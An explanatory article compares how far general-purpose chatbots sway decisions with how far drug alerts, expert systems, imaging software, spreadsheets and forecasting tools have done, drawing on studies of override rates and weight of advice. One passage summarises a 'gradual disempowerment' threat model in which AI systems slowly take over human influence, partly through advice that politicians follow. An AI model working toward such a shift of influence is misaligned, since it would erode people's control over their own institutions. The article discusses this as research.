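# How chatbot advice differs from earlier clinical and business decision-support systems

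## What advice is and how its influence is measured

Decision support is any tool or person that supplies information or recommendations to someone who keeps the authority to decide. Doctors and managers have used it for decades. Hospital software warns doctors who order two drugs that interact, and diagnostic programs suggest diseases that fit a list of symptoms. Spreadsheets and forecasting packages supply figures for budgets and stock orders, and consultants recommend decisions to boards. General-purpose chatbots have become another form of decision support since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Finding out whether they influence professional decisions more than earlier tools requires a measure of influence, and hospitals, firms and psychology laboratories use different ones.

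A large language model is a statistical model that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues, and has then been trained further to answer questions. A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational program that runs on such a model and that its makers have not limited to one kind of decision. A drug-warning program, by contrast, follows rules that someone has written, such as showing a warning when a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient who takes a blood thinner. It applies each rule the same way every time, and only to the cases the rule covers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a "ladder of generality" in computing, on which each higher rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do something new. A chatbot user can type a new question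 without anyone first having to write a rule for it.

### Advice, information, instruction and delegation

Advice is a recommendation that its recipient may refuse. A laboratory analyser that reports a patient's potassium level supplies information, since the doctor still has to work out what the number means for that patient. A monthly sales report does the same for a shop manager. A program gives advice when it uses the potassium result to suggest stopping one of the patient's drugs, as does a consultant who uses the sales report to recommend closing the shop. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, makes the same distinction between conventional instruments, which supply data for the clinician to interpret, and AI systems, which supply interpretations, suggestions and risk estimates that enter the clinician's deliberation directly.

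A person given an instruction has no right to refuse it. A hospital rule that bars a nurse from giving a high-risk drug without a second signature is an instruction, and so is a price that head office fixes for every branch. When a decision is delegated, the person no longer makes it. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which an autonomous system screened for diabetic eye disease with no specialist checking its reading at the point of care. A firm delegates in the same way when its stock software sends orders to suppliers by itself.

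Advice can become delegation without anyone deciding that it should. If a doctor accepts every suggestion a program makes, the program's suggestions become the decisions, whoever is responsible under hospital policy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system that needs a person to approve every action tends either to turn that person into "a rubber stamp" or to lose out to a less safe competitor that skips the step. Whether a tool gives advice therefore depends partly on how people respond to it, which has to be measured.

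### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists have a standard way of measuring that response, the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, the judge, makes a first estimate of some quantity, such as the value of the coins in a jar. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final one. The influence of the advice is the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

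weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a manager first forecasts sales of 100 units, an adviser says 140, and the manager settles on 120. The weight of advice is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 20 / 40 = 0.5. A manager who stays at 100 gives the advice a weight of 0, and one who moves to 140 gives it a weight of 1. The weight falls below 0 if the manager moves away from the advice and rises above 1 if the manager overshoots it. The ratio becomes erratic when the advice is very close to the first estimate.

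The weight a judge should give to advice depends on how accurate the judge and the adviser are. Suppose that the judge's first estimate and the advice are both right on average, and that their errors are independent, with variances V₁ for the judge and V₂ for the adviser. A final estimate that puts weight w on the advice has an error variance of (1 − w)²V₁ + w²V₂, which is smallest at w = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂). The best weight is therefore 0.5 if the judge and adviser are equally accurate, and 0.75 if the adviser's error variance is a third of the judge's.

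Studies usually find that people give advice less weight than a norm such as the one above would recommend. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on the subject, uses the standard term for this, egocentric discounting. One explanation, from Yaniv and colleagues (2012), is that people know the reasons behind their own opinion but can't see the reasons behind anyone else's. If they weigh opinions by the evidence they have for each, they will favor their own. This explanation matters for chatbots because they can give reasons for a recommendation at whatever length the user wants, while a drug alert usually comes with a line or two.

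*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) gives an idea of how much advice influences people, and of how far the estimate depends on the way it is calculated. In its experiment, 69 participants played a city manager as part of a university course. In the first block of rounds, they read about a municipal problem, such as how many applications a grant scheme would attract, and made a forecast. They then saw a recommended number labelled as coming from a municipal decision-support system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers had set all the recommendations beforehand, so no live AI took part.

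A single weight fitted to all the rounds for each label was 0.65 for the municipal system and 0.55 for both the personal assistant and the human expert. Calculating the weight of advice round by round, then averaging within each participant and across participants, gave 0.38 for the municipal system, 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the human expert. The second calculation used the same rounds, except for three in which the advice was almost identical to the first forecast. The fitted weights are higher because they count each round in proportion to the square of the distance between the first forecast and the advice. For example, if a participant moves 1 unit towards advice that is 10 units away in one round, and 70 units towards advice that is 100 units away in another, the plain average of 0.1 and 0.7 is 0.4. The fitted weight is 0.69, because the second round counts a hundred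 times as much as the first.

The municipal system ranks highest on one calculation and lowest on the other. Neither ranking means much, because the uncertainty ranges around the fitted weights overlap heavily, tests on the averages showed no reliable difference between any two advisers, and each label was used with different tasks. But a reader comparing a 0.65 from one laboratory with a 0.38 from another could easily conclude that the first adviser had nearly twice the influence of the second, when the only difference was the estimator.

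### Whether people ask at all

Weight of advice measures influence only after the judge has seen the advice. The consultation rate is the share of decisions for which a person consults an adviser, and Liu and Sinchaisri measured it separately. In ten further rounds, participants could see the personal assistant's number only if they typed in a code before a timer ran out. They obtained the advice in 50.7% of rounds with a four-character code and ten seconds, but in only 19.6% with ten characters and eight seconds. The share of rounds in which they tried to obtain it fell less, from 53.6% to 42.0%. The longer codes also came later in the game and with different tasks, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the extra effort. Participants also varied widely. Of the 69, 20 never obtained the advice and three obtained it in every round.

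An adviser's total influence depends on how often people see its advice and how much weight they give it. If people consult an adviser on one decision in five and give its advice a weight of 0.6 when they do, it moves their decisions on average 0.12 of the way towards its advice. An adviser whose advice is always on the screen but gets half that weight moves them 0.3 of the way.

A new adviser may also gain influence by reducing that of existing ones. Yaniv and colleagues report that people give a set of outside opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. The city-manager game hints at the same pattern. The fitted weight on the participant's own forecast was 0.35 both with the municipal system alone and with the personal assistant also on screen. The municipal system's weight was 0.65 alone but 0.37 alongside the assistant, which received the remaining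 0.28. This is only suggestive, because the tasks differed between the two conditions and the estimates are rough. Still, a chatbot could quite possibly gain influence over a doctor by reducing the influence of the hospital's other software, without making the doctor any more open to advice.

### What hospitals and firms count

Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, sorted 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 into two streams, laboratory experiments and observation in organisations. Outside the laboratory, doctors aren't asked for a first estimate before each decision, so researchers have to rely on the records that decisions leave. For software, these are mostly counts of the advice people accepted and dismissed.

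An alert is a message that software shows a clinician unasked, usually because a case has triggered a rule. An override is a decision to go against a recommendation or dismiss an alert, and the override rate is the share of recommendations or alerts that people override. Adherence is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the advice. Neither rate measures whether the advice was good. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. A doctor who follows the 80 right ones and rejects the 20 wrong ones has an adherence of 80% and an override rate of 20%. So does a doctor who follows 80 at random, accepting about 16 wrong recommendations and rejecting about 16 right ones.

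The first doctor shows appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In Sánchez's description, a doctor might work out some possible diagnoses before consulting the program, then weigh its answer alongside the other evidence and look into any point where it differs from the doctor's own. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect the evidence against it. Overrides may come from algorithm aversion, the habit of giving an algorithm's advice less weight than the same advice from a person, or from good judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis prediction tool from the health-records company Epic that missed two thirds of sepsis cases when hospitals used it. It also swamped physicians with false alerts, so those who dismissed most of the alerts were using it about as well as anyone could.

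Following advice also differs from benefiting from it. Rader, Larrick and Soll (2017), in *Advice as a form of social influence*, reviewed the advice experiments and concluded that people have mixed success in using other people's judgments to become more accurate. In the city-manager game, the average error fell in every block, from 69.4 to 45.6 in the first, but the game had no group that revised its forecasts without advice, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the advice. Whether people like an adviser is another separate question, and a satisfaction survey can't replace any of these measures.

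### Why an override rate and a weight of advice do not compare

A high override rate for hospital alerts and a fairly high weight of advice for chatbot answers do not show that chatbots have more influence. In an invented hospital, doctors write 1,000 prescriptions in a day. Software raises alerts on 100 of them, and the doctors dismiss 90 and change 10, an override rate of 90%. The doctors also ask a chatbot about 50 other prescriptions, and in 40 of those the final prescription matches the answer, an adherence rate of 80%. In 30 of the 40, however, the doctor already had that prescription in mind and wanted reassurance, so the chatbot changed 10 prescriptions, the same number as the alerts.

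Much of the difference between the two rates comes from who started the exchange. A doctor who asks a question has some doubt about the answer, and doubt makes people more willing to change their minds. An alert is unrequested advice that appears whenever a rule is triggered, so it can prompt a busy doctor to reconsider an order they have already thought through. Override rates include all of these unwanted interruptions, while weight of advice for requested answers excludes every case in which the doctor saw no need to ask.

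The scales used to measure influence also differ. If a doctor first orders 100 mg, the software recommends 60 mg and the doctor settles on 80 mg, the doctor has moved halfway toward the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A log that records only whether the final order matches the recommendation will count the same decision as an override. In a fair test, researchers would present the same recommendation on the same cases, randomly as an alert or as a chatbot's answer. Either both would be requested or neither would, and researchers would record what the clinician intended to order before seeing the recommendation.

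### The argument for greater influence

The case that chatbots have more sway than earlier decision support runs in four steps.

1. Earlier tools had little sway over the people who used them.
2. General-purpose chatbots differ from those tools in fluency (they answer in confident, well-formed prose), breadth (one program takes any question), personalization (the answer fits the user and the user's situation) and persuasive argument (they give reasons and reply to objections).
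3. Each of these differences adds weight to the advice.
4. So chatbots carry more weight than earlier tools.

The first step is a historical claim, and it groups together tools as different as pop-up warnings and consulting firms. Testing the third step requires experiments that vary one feature at a time. Even if the third step holds, the conclusion does not necessarily follow. For example, breadth might lead people to consult a chatbot more often without changing how much weight they give each answer. A personalized answer that merely agrees with the user might earn a lot of goodwill without changing the decision.

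Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be absorbed over decades, as electricity and computers were, because organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They note that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A low consultation rate limits chatbots' influence, however much weight people give their advice. That estimate is now two years old, though, and employees can consult chatbots without waiting for their organisations to change. Liu and Sinchaisri consider an employee who receives a recommendation from the company's system and then asks a personal assistant for a second opinion, which requires no decision by the company. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

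They may nevertheless expect managers to rely on AI a good deal. In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum interpreted an interview with Narayanan as saying that, in the not-too-distant future, chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI systems. Narayanan might well put it differently.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states, without a sudden seizure of power by machines. In their account, this happens mainly because AI replaces people, rather than because it advises them. On this view, governments and markets serve people tolerably well partly because they need people's labour, taxes and cooperation, and that need shrinks as AI takes over the work. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique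 of such scenarios, counts this one among those that assume uninterrupted technical progress.

Advice is one of several ways AI systems could gain influence. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still formally make decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is. If people give chatbots' advice great weight, influence can shift to AI in this way before any parliament or company delegates decisions to it. If people discount that advice as they tend to discount other people's, it will shift little influence, and the prediction that AI will gain influence has to rest on the replacement of human work.

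## Clinical alerts and diagnostic expert systems

The argument that chatbots influence people more than earlier tools did starts from the claim that those tools had little influence on their users. Drug alerts are the best evidence for that claim, because hospital computers log each alert and the doctor's response, and according to these logs doctors override most alerts. But the logs can't be used to judge whether a doctor was right to override an alert, and some other clinical software has influenced its users a good deal, even when its advice was wrong.

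### How a drug alert works

Alerts depend on computerised order entry, in which doctors order drugs on a screen instead of writing prescriptions by hand. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, describe the process at two university hospitals in Riyadh:

1. The doctor enters an order for a drug.
2. The software compares the order with the patient's health record, the patient's current and past drugs, and a set of rules. The hospitals got a standard set of rules with the ordering system, and their pharmacists adapted some of them to local practice.
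3. If the order matches a rule, a message appears. It might warn that the patient is allergic to the drug or already takes it.
4. The doctor cancels the order, changes it, or overrides the alert and leaves the order as it was.
5. A doctor who overrides the alert has to pick a reason from a menu and can then type an explanation.

The Riyadh alerts are soft stops, which always let the doctor proceed. A hard stop blocks the order, so it is an instruction rather than advice. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes active alerts, which interrupt the doctor and require a response, from passive alerts, which only appear on the screen. The Seoul emergency department in the study uses passive alerts, so a doctor there can override an alert by not reading it.

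The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts are not very informative. In Riyadh, doctors most often chose "physician approved override", which accounted for 43.3% of overrides. Another 37.7% were recorded as having no reason selected. Doctors rarely typed an explanation, and 68% of the entries they typed were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh".

### How often doctors override alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies and finds average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. The table below gives three rates with their denominators. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) covers the same Seoul emergency department that Park and colleagues studied, a few years earlier. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical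 Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) covers a 326-bed hospital in Medina.

| Setting | Alerts | Overridden | Override rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hospitals in Riyadh, 2015–17, all drug alerts | 4,446,730 | 4,231,743 | 95.2% | Alsaidan and colleagues |
| Emergency department in Seoul, 2016–17, all drug alerts | 102,887 | 65,616 | 63.8% | Yoo and colleagues |
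| Hospital in Medina, 2020, drug-interaction alerts for inpatients | 7,098 | 6,551 | 92.3% | Alanazi and colleagues |

The Riyadh rate is due in large part to warnings about duplicate drugs, which made up almost 80% of the alerts there. A doctor prescribing 9 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner, has to combine tablets of different strengths, and this alone can trigger several duplicate alerts. For hospital inpatients, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs doctors ordered.

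The Seoul override rate is lower, but it is probably an underestimate. Yoo and colleagues used the log, which records an alert as accepted if the doctor changes or drops the order. When Park and colleagues read patients' charts, they found that doctors often dropped an order after an alert and then placed the same order again within 48 hours. Of the 382 alerts they examined, 200 were logged as overridden and 182 as accepted. From the charts, they counted 355 as overridden, so at least 155 of the 182 logged acceptances were overrides. Their sample came from 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often override, so their override rate of 92.9% does not apply to the whole department. Still, any hospital that relies on its log could be undercounting overrides in the same way.

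The Medina rate may instead understate the alerts' effect. In 60% of the overrides there, the doctor's stated reason was that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. If they did so, the alert changed the patient's care even though the log recorded an override.

Siru Liu, who studies decision support at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, has said that clinicians accept only 10% of alerts. She did not name a hospital or say how many alerts the figure was based on, so it is a rule of thumb for the field and not a measured rate at Vanderbilt. It is consistent with the figures from Riyadh and Medina.

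### Whether doctors are right to override

Good doctors can be expected to override a high share of alerts if serious problems are rare. Suppose that doctors write 10,000 orders, of which 100 (1%) contain a serious problem. The software's sensitivity is the share of problem orders that trigger an alert, and its specificity is the share of sound orders that don't. If both are 90%, the software raises alerts on 90 of the 100 problem orders and 990 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 90 of those 1,080 alerts (8.3%) are right.

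A doctor with perfect judgment would override the other 990, an override rate of 91.7%, which is almost the same as the rate in Medina. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have a rate of 100% and would let all 90 problems through. The two rates differ by only about eight percentage points, so a hospital that tracks only the override rate could easily miss the software's whole benefit.

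Making the software more sensitive barely helps. If it caught all 100 problem orders, 100 of 1,090 alerts would be right, or 9.2%. Raising its specificity to 99% instead would cut false alerts to 99, and 90 of 189 alerts would be right, or 48%. But specificity is hard to raise with simple rules. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, explain that many allergy alerts come from rules that cover a whole class of related drugs, including some unlikely to cause a reaction. Others come from records that list an ordinary side effect as an allergy.

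Chart reviews suggest that many real alerts are about as unreliable as those in the example. In Seoul, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant and the doctor's response appropriate in 353 cases (92.4%). The sample makes alerts look worse than they are because Park and colleagues deliberately chose drugs whose alerts doctors often override. They also left out drug interactions. The reviewers often disagreed before discussing a case, with a kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) of 0.47 for the alerts and only 0.28 for the doctors' responses.

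In a study in Riyadh by Alsaidan and colleagues, two pharmacists reviewed 307 cases in which doctors had overridden an alert, and judged 244 of the overrides (79.5%) appropriate. The study reviewed roughly equal numbers of most types of alert, although duplicate-drug alerts were far more common than the rest. Weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it raises the appropriate share to about 87%. However, the pharmacists approved only 39 of 74 overrides for the two types of allergy alert, which were a tiny fraction of all alerts but among the most important.

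Studies differ widely on how often doctors are right to override alerts. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts. Each research team wrote its own criteria, so some of that spread comes from differences in how overrides were judged rather than in what doctors did. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects. Légat and colleagues found only one study of what happened to patients after doctors overrode allergy alerts, and it found that harm was infrequent.

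### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in doctors' responsiveness to alerts as they see more of them. A doctor who has dismissed 50 useless warnings has good reason to expect the next one to be useless, and reading it takes time. Dismissing it unread is usually harmless, but the doctor will also dismiss the rare important one. Légat and colleagues note that fatigue from one type of alert can also make doctors less responsive to other types. Frequent duplicate-drug warnings could therefore make doctors less likely to act on an allergy warning.

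The Seoul chart review gives some evidence of this. Doctors were right in the vast majority of cases, but they responded inappropriately to 15 of the 28 alerts that the reviewers considered relevant. Park and colleagues suggest habit as a cause, but they also mention unclear wording, and 28 alerts are too few to distinguish between the two.

Override rates have also risen over time. Légat and colleagues cite a study of two large medical centres in which doctors overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. The increase could mean that the alerts got worse, for instance because allergy lists filled up with outdated entries, rather than that doctors became more willing to dismiss them.

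Doctors still pay some attention to alerts. In the Seoul log, they overrode 68.6% of alerts for patients with the least severe conditions and 57.1% for those with the most severe. Residents (doctors in training) overrode 64.2%, compared with 55.9% for senior faculty, although experienced doctors might seem to need the warnings less. These differences remained after Yoo and colleagues adjusted for the type of alert and the patient's complaint. Because the figures come from the log, the differences may partly reflect who places an order again later.

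Fewer and more precise alerts ought to help. According to Légat and colleagues, doctors are more likely to accept an allergy alert when they rarely see such alerts and when the alert names the exact drug on the patient's list instead of a related one.

### Effects on patient care

Controlled trials measure whether decision support changes what happens to patients. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 such trials. On average, the systems modestly improved care, such as whether patients received a recommended treatment, but the effect varied widely from trial to trial. The 30 trials that also reported clinical outcomes showed no significant improvement in them. An accompanying editorial by Sarkar called the systems' performance disappointing.

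*Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management* (2011), an earlier review of 55 randomised trials, reached a similar result for long-term illnesses. Care improved in 25 of the 48 trials that measured it (52%), and patients' health improved in 11 of the 36 that measured health (31%). Most of the health measures were indirect, such as test results, so the trials offer little evidence on deaths or serious illness.

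The modest benefit is compatible with the high override rates, because doctors don't need to accept many alerts for the software to do some good. In the example above, doctors who overrode 92% of alerts would still correct 90 of the 100 problem orders, though real doctors do less well.

The trials provide less evidence of how much weight doctors gave the advice, because researchers rarely recorded whether doctors used the system at all. According to Healthcare Economist, *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) found that only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported uptake, which averaged 34.2% in those studies. Such low use would by itself keep the average effect small.

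### Diagnostic programs that doctors had to consult

The first diagnostic programs required even more of the doctor. Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. It was an expert system, a program that reasons with rules taken from human specialists, and it had several hundred rules. One rule was that if the bacteria were in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the infection had probably entered through the gut, there was suggestive evidence of *Bacteroides* bacteria. MYCIN worked backwards from possible conclusions and displayed a question whenever a rule needed a fact about the patient. The doctor typed the answers one by one, and a session could take half an hour or more.

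In a 1979 test, eight specialists rated treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing their source. They considered MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Even so, hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care.

A team at the University of Pittsburgh developed INTERNIST-1 around the knowledge of the physician Jack Myers. It covered more than 500 diseases in internal medicine. The doctor entered the patient's symptoms, signs and test results. The program scored each disease by how well it explained these findings and took off points for expected findings that were missing. In a 1982 test on 19 difficult published cases with 43 confirmed diagnoses, it identified 25 of them. The patients' own doctors had identified 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in print had identified 35. Its developers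 concluded that it wasn't reliable enough for clinical use.

DXplain, developed at Massachusetts General Hospital in the 1980s, was simpler to use. A doctor typed in a list of findings and received a ranked list of possible diseases, with an explanation of why each was included. It has lasted much longer than the other two, and medical schools have used it for teaching.

Doctors rarely used these programs, partly because of their errors and partly for practical reasons. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes the early systems as mainly stand-alone tools. A doctor had to leave the patient's chart, open a separate program and type in the case by hand, so in a busy clinic it was quicker to ask a colleague. The program could also help only if the doctor already suspected they needed help.

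Randolph Miller, who had helped build INTERNIST-1, and Fred Masarie argued in 1990 that the underlying design was wrong. In what they called the "Greek Oracle" model, the doctor supplied the facts, waited passively while the program worked, and then received a diagnosis. But the doctor had examined the patient and knew far more about the case than anyone could type in. Miller and Masarie wanted doctors to stay in control, using a program's knowledge where it helped and ignoring the rest. Their successor to INTERNIST-1, Quick Medical Reference, let doctors look up single pieces of its knowledge, such as the findings expected with a given disease.

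Expert systems had little influence because doctors rarely consulted them. Doctors see alerts all day, whether they want them or not, but ignore most of them, so alerts have had little influence either.

### Advice that doctors followed too readily

Doctors who interpret medical images have sometimes relied on software too much. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw a suggested rating for each one and believed it came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

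| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The table probably overstates the harm compared with reading alone, because correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a system in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. But the gap is too large for these points to fully explain.

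A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), did compare readings with and without software. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. When the software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the inexperienced readers' normal ratings fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30, while the very experienced readers' stayed at 19 of 30. Experience protected readers completely here but only partly in the mammogram experiment, though with so few readers in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

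Software can also mislead by leaving something out. Sánchez reports a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers typically caught 71% when working alone and 39% when working with it.

These are laboratory findings, but software also influences doctors during real procedures, often to the patient's benefit. In a trial of 685 people having a colonoscopy, some patients' doctors had a program that marked possible growths on the live video. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of those patients and 40.4% of the others.

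The Epic sepsis tool that Narayanan and Kapoor cite is a different case, because hospitals relied on it more than its accuracy justified.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic's sepsis model gives each patient a risk score and raises an alert when the score is high enough. Hundreds of American hospitals had already installed it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reported an AUC of 0.63. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

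At the alert threshold in that test, only 12% of alerts were right. As in the drug-order example, the rate was low partly because the condition was uncommon, with sepsis occurring in 7% of stays. Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributes the difference to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. AUCs elsewhere have ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

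Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

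None of these studies measured how often doctors acted on the sepsis alerts, so they do not show that doctors followed bad advice. The hospitals trusted the model too much, because they bought it and kept it running without checking its accuracy on their own patients. A doctor who sees one alert at a time would have difficulty noticing that seven in eight are false.

Drug alerts and the early expert systems therefore had little influence on doctors, but software that helps them read images did. The difference probably depends less on how advanced the software is than on when its advice arrives and how easily the doctor can judge it. A doctor who gets a drug alert often knows why it doesn't apply, whereas a radiologist sees a suggested mammogram rating while still deciding how to interpret a difficult image.

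## Spreadsheets and forecasting software

Clinical software raises alerts and suggests diagnoses, but the spreadsheet, which many managers rely on, only calculates results from the assumptions and formulas a manager enters. Its output is information rather than advice. Forecasting software does give advice, by recommending a sales figure or a price, and several firms have kept records of how their managers responded to it.

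### How a spreadsheet influences a decision

A manager working out whether a second shop would be profitable might assume first-year sales of £500,000, growing 5% a year, and costs of £490,000, growing 3% a year. The spreadsheet would then give a fifth-year profit of £56,254. Although this figure is given to the pound, it is no more certain than the guess of 5%. If sales grow by 4% instead, the profit drops to £33,430, about 40% less.

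The manager's choice of rows matters as much as the numbers. If there is no row for customers who would move from the first shop to the second, the profit will look too high at every growth rate the manager tries, and nothing on the screen will show that a row is missing. Such omissions are common. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) describes an experiment in which 31% of errors were omissions, 45% were errors of logic, and 23% were mechanical slips, such as pointing a formula at the wrong cell.

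Spreadsheet figures often reach the top of an organisation. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, cites a survey in which 256 people each described one spreadsheet they had built. Asked who was the most senior person to use its data, 42% named their chief executive.

### How often spreadsheets are wrong

Panko's 2016 paper combines audits of 85 spreadsheets that organisations were using. Commercial firms did most of the audits, spending several days on each spreadsheet. The auditors found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets. One would expect such a high share even from quite careful work. In *Correctness is not enough*, Pryor (2008) explains that if people get a proportion p of formulas wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n formulas is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In 14 laboratory studies, people working alone got 3.9% of cells wrong on average. At that rate, the chance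 of an error is 63% in a spreadsheet with 25 formulas and 98% in one with 100. Even at 0.38%, the lowest rate in the field audits, the chance for 100 formulas is about a third.

It is much less clear how many of these errors would change a decision. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), two heads of spreadsheet-auditing businesses independently gave figures suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper". Yet in one of the audits Panko lists, 91% of 23 spreadsheets were off by at least 5%. Pryor points out that studies define significant errors differently, and that auditors may have examined spreadsheets people already suspected. The 94% figure therefore can't be applied to spreadsheets in general.

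People are poor at finding these errors. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, people inspecting a spreadsheet caught an average of 60% of the errors. They are also too confident in their own work. In an experiment described in Panko's 2000 paper, the median participant estimated a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% had made one. Even after being told this, well over half raised their hands when asked if they were among the 14% who had made none. A manager who checks only whether the bottom line looks reasonable will catch even fewer errors, since a wrong total often looks as plausible as the right one.

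### The Reinhart–Rogoff spreadsheet

In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which compared growth in 20 advanced economies since 1946 at different levels of public debt. Average growth was at least 2.8% a year when debt was below 90% of national income and −0.1% when it was above. Politicians in America and Europe cited the 90% threshold when they argued for cutting public spending.

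Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a course and couldn't. He asked Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff for their working spreadsheet, and they sent it. In 2013 he, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin reported that the formula for the average covered rows 30 to 44 when the data ran to row 49, so it left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

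Of those five, only Belgium had any years above 90% in the data Reinhart and Rogoff used, and adding it raised the average by 0.3 percentage points. Two deliberate choices had a larger effect. They had excluded some early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and they had given every country the same weight, however many years of high debt it had. New Zealand's economy shrank by nearly 8% in 1951, its only high-debt year in the data, and that year counted as much as Britain's 19 high-debt years, when growth averaged 2.4%. When Herndon and his co-authors included the missing data and weighted each year equally, average growth above the threshold was 2.2%.

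The error survived for three years because readers saw the averages but not the cells behind them. The result was also plausible, and many of the people citing it wanted it to be true. Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that the formula was wrong but defended their other choices and noted that growth was still lower at high levels of debt, as it was in the corrected averages. It is hard to say how much the paper changed any government's budget, because many governments had other reasons to cut spending.

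### How planners use demand forecasts

Firms that make or sell thousands of products can't think about each one from scratch, so they use software to predict sales. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Three were manufacturers, of medicines, food and household cleaning products, and the fourth was a national retailer. All four worked in broadly the same way:

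1. At the start of each month or week, the software forecasts sales of each product from its past sales.
2. Staff from marketing, sales, production and forecasting discuss the figures, along with information the software lacks, such as a coming promotion.
3. They agree on a final forecast.
4. The firm plans its stock and production to match.

The software mostly used versions of exponential smoothing, which moves the last forecast part of the way towards the latest sales:

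new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest sales − old forecast)

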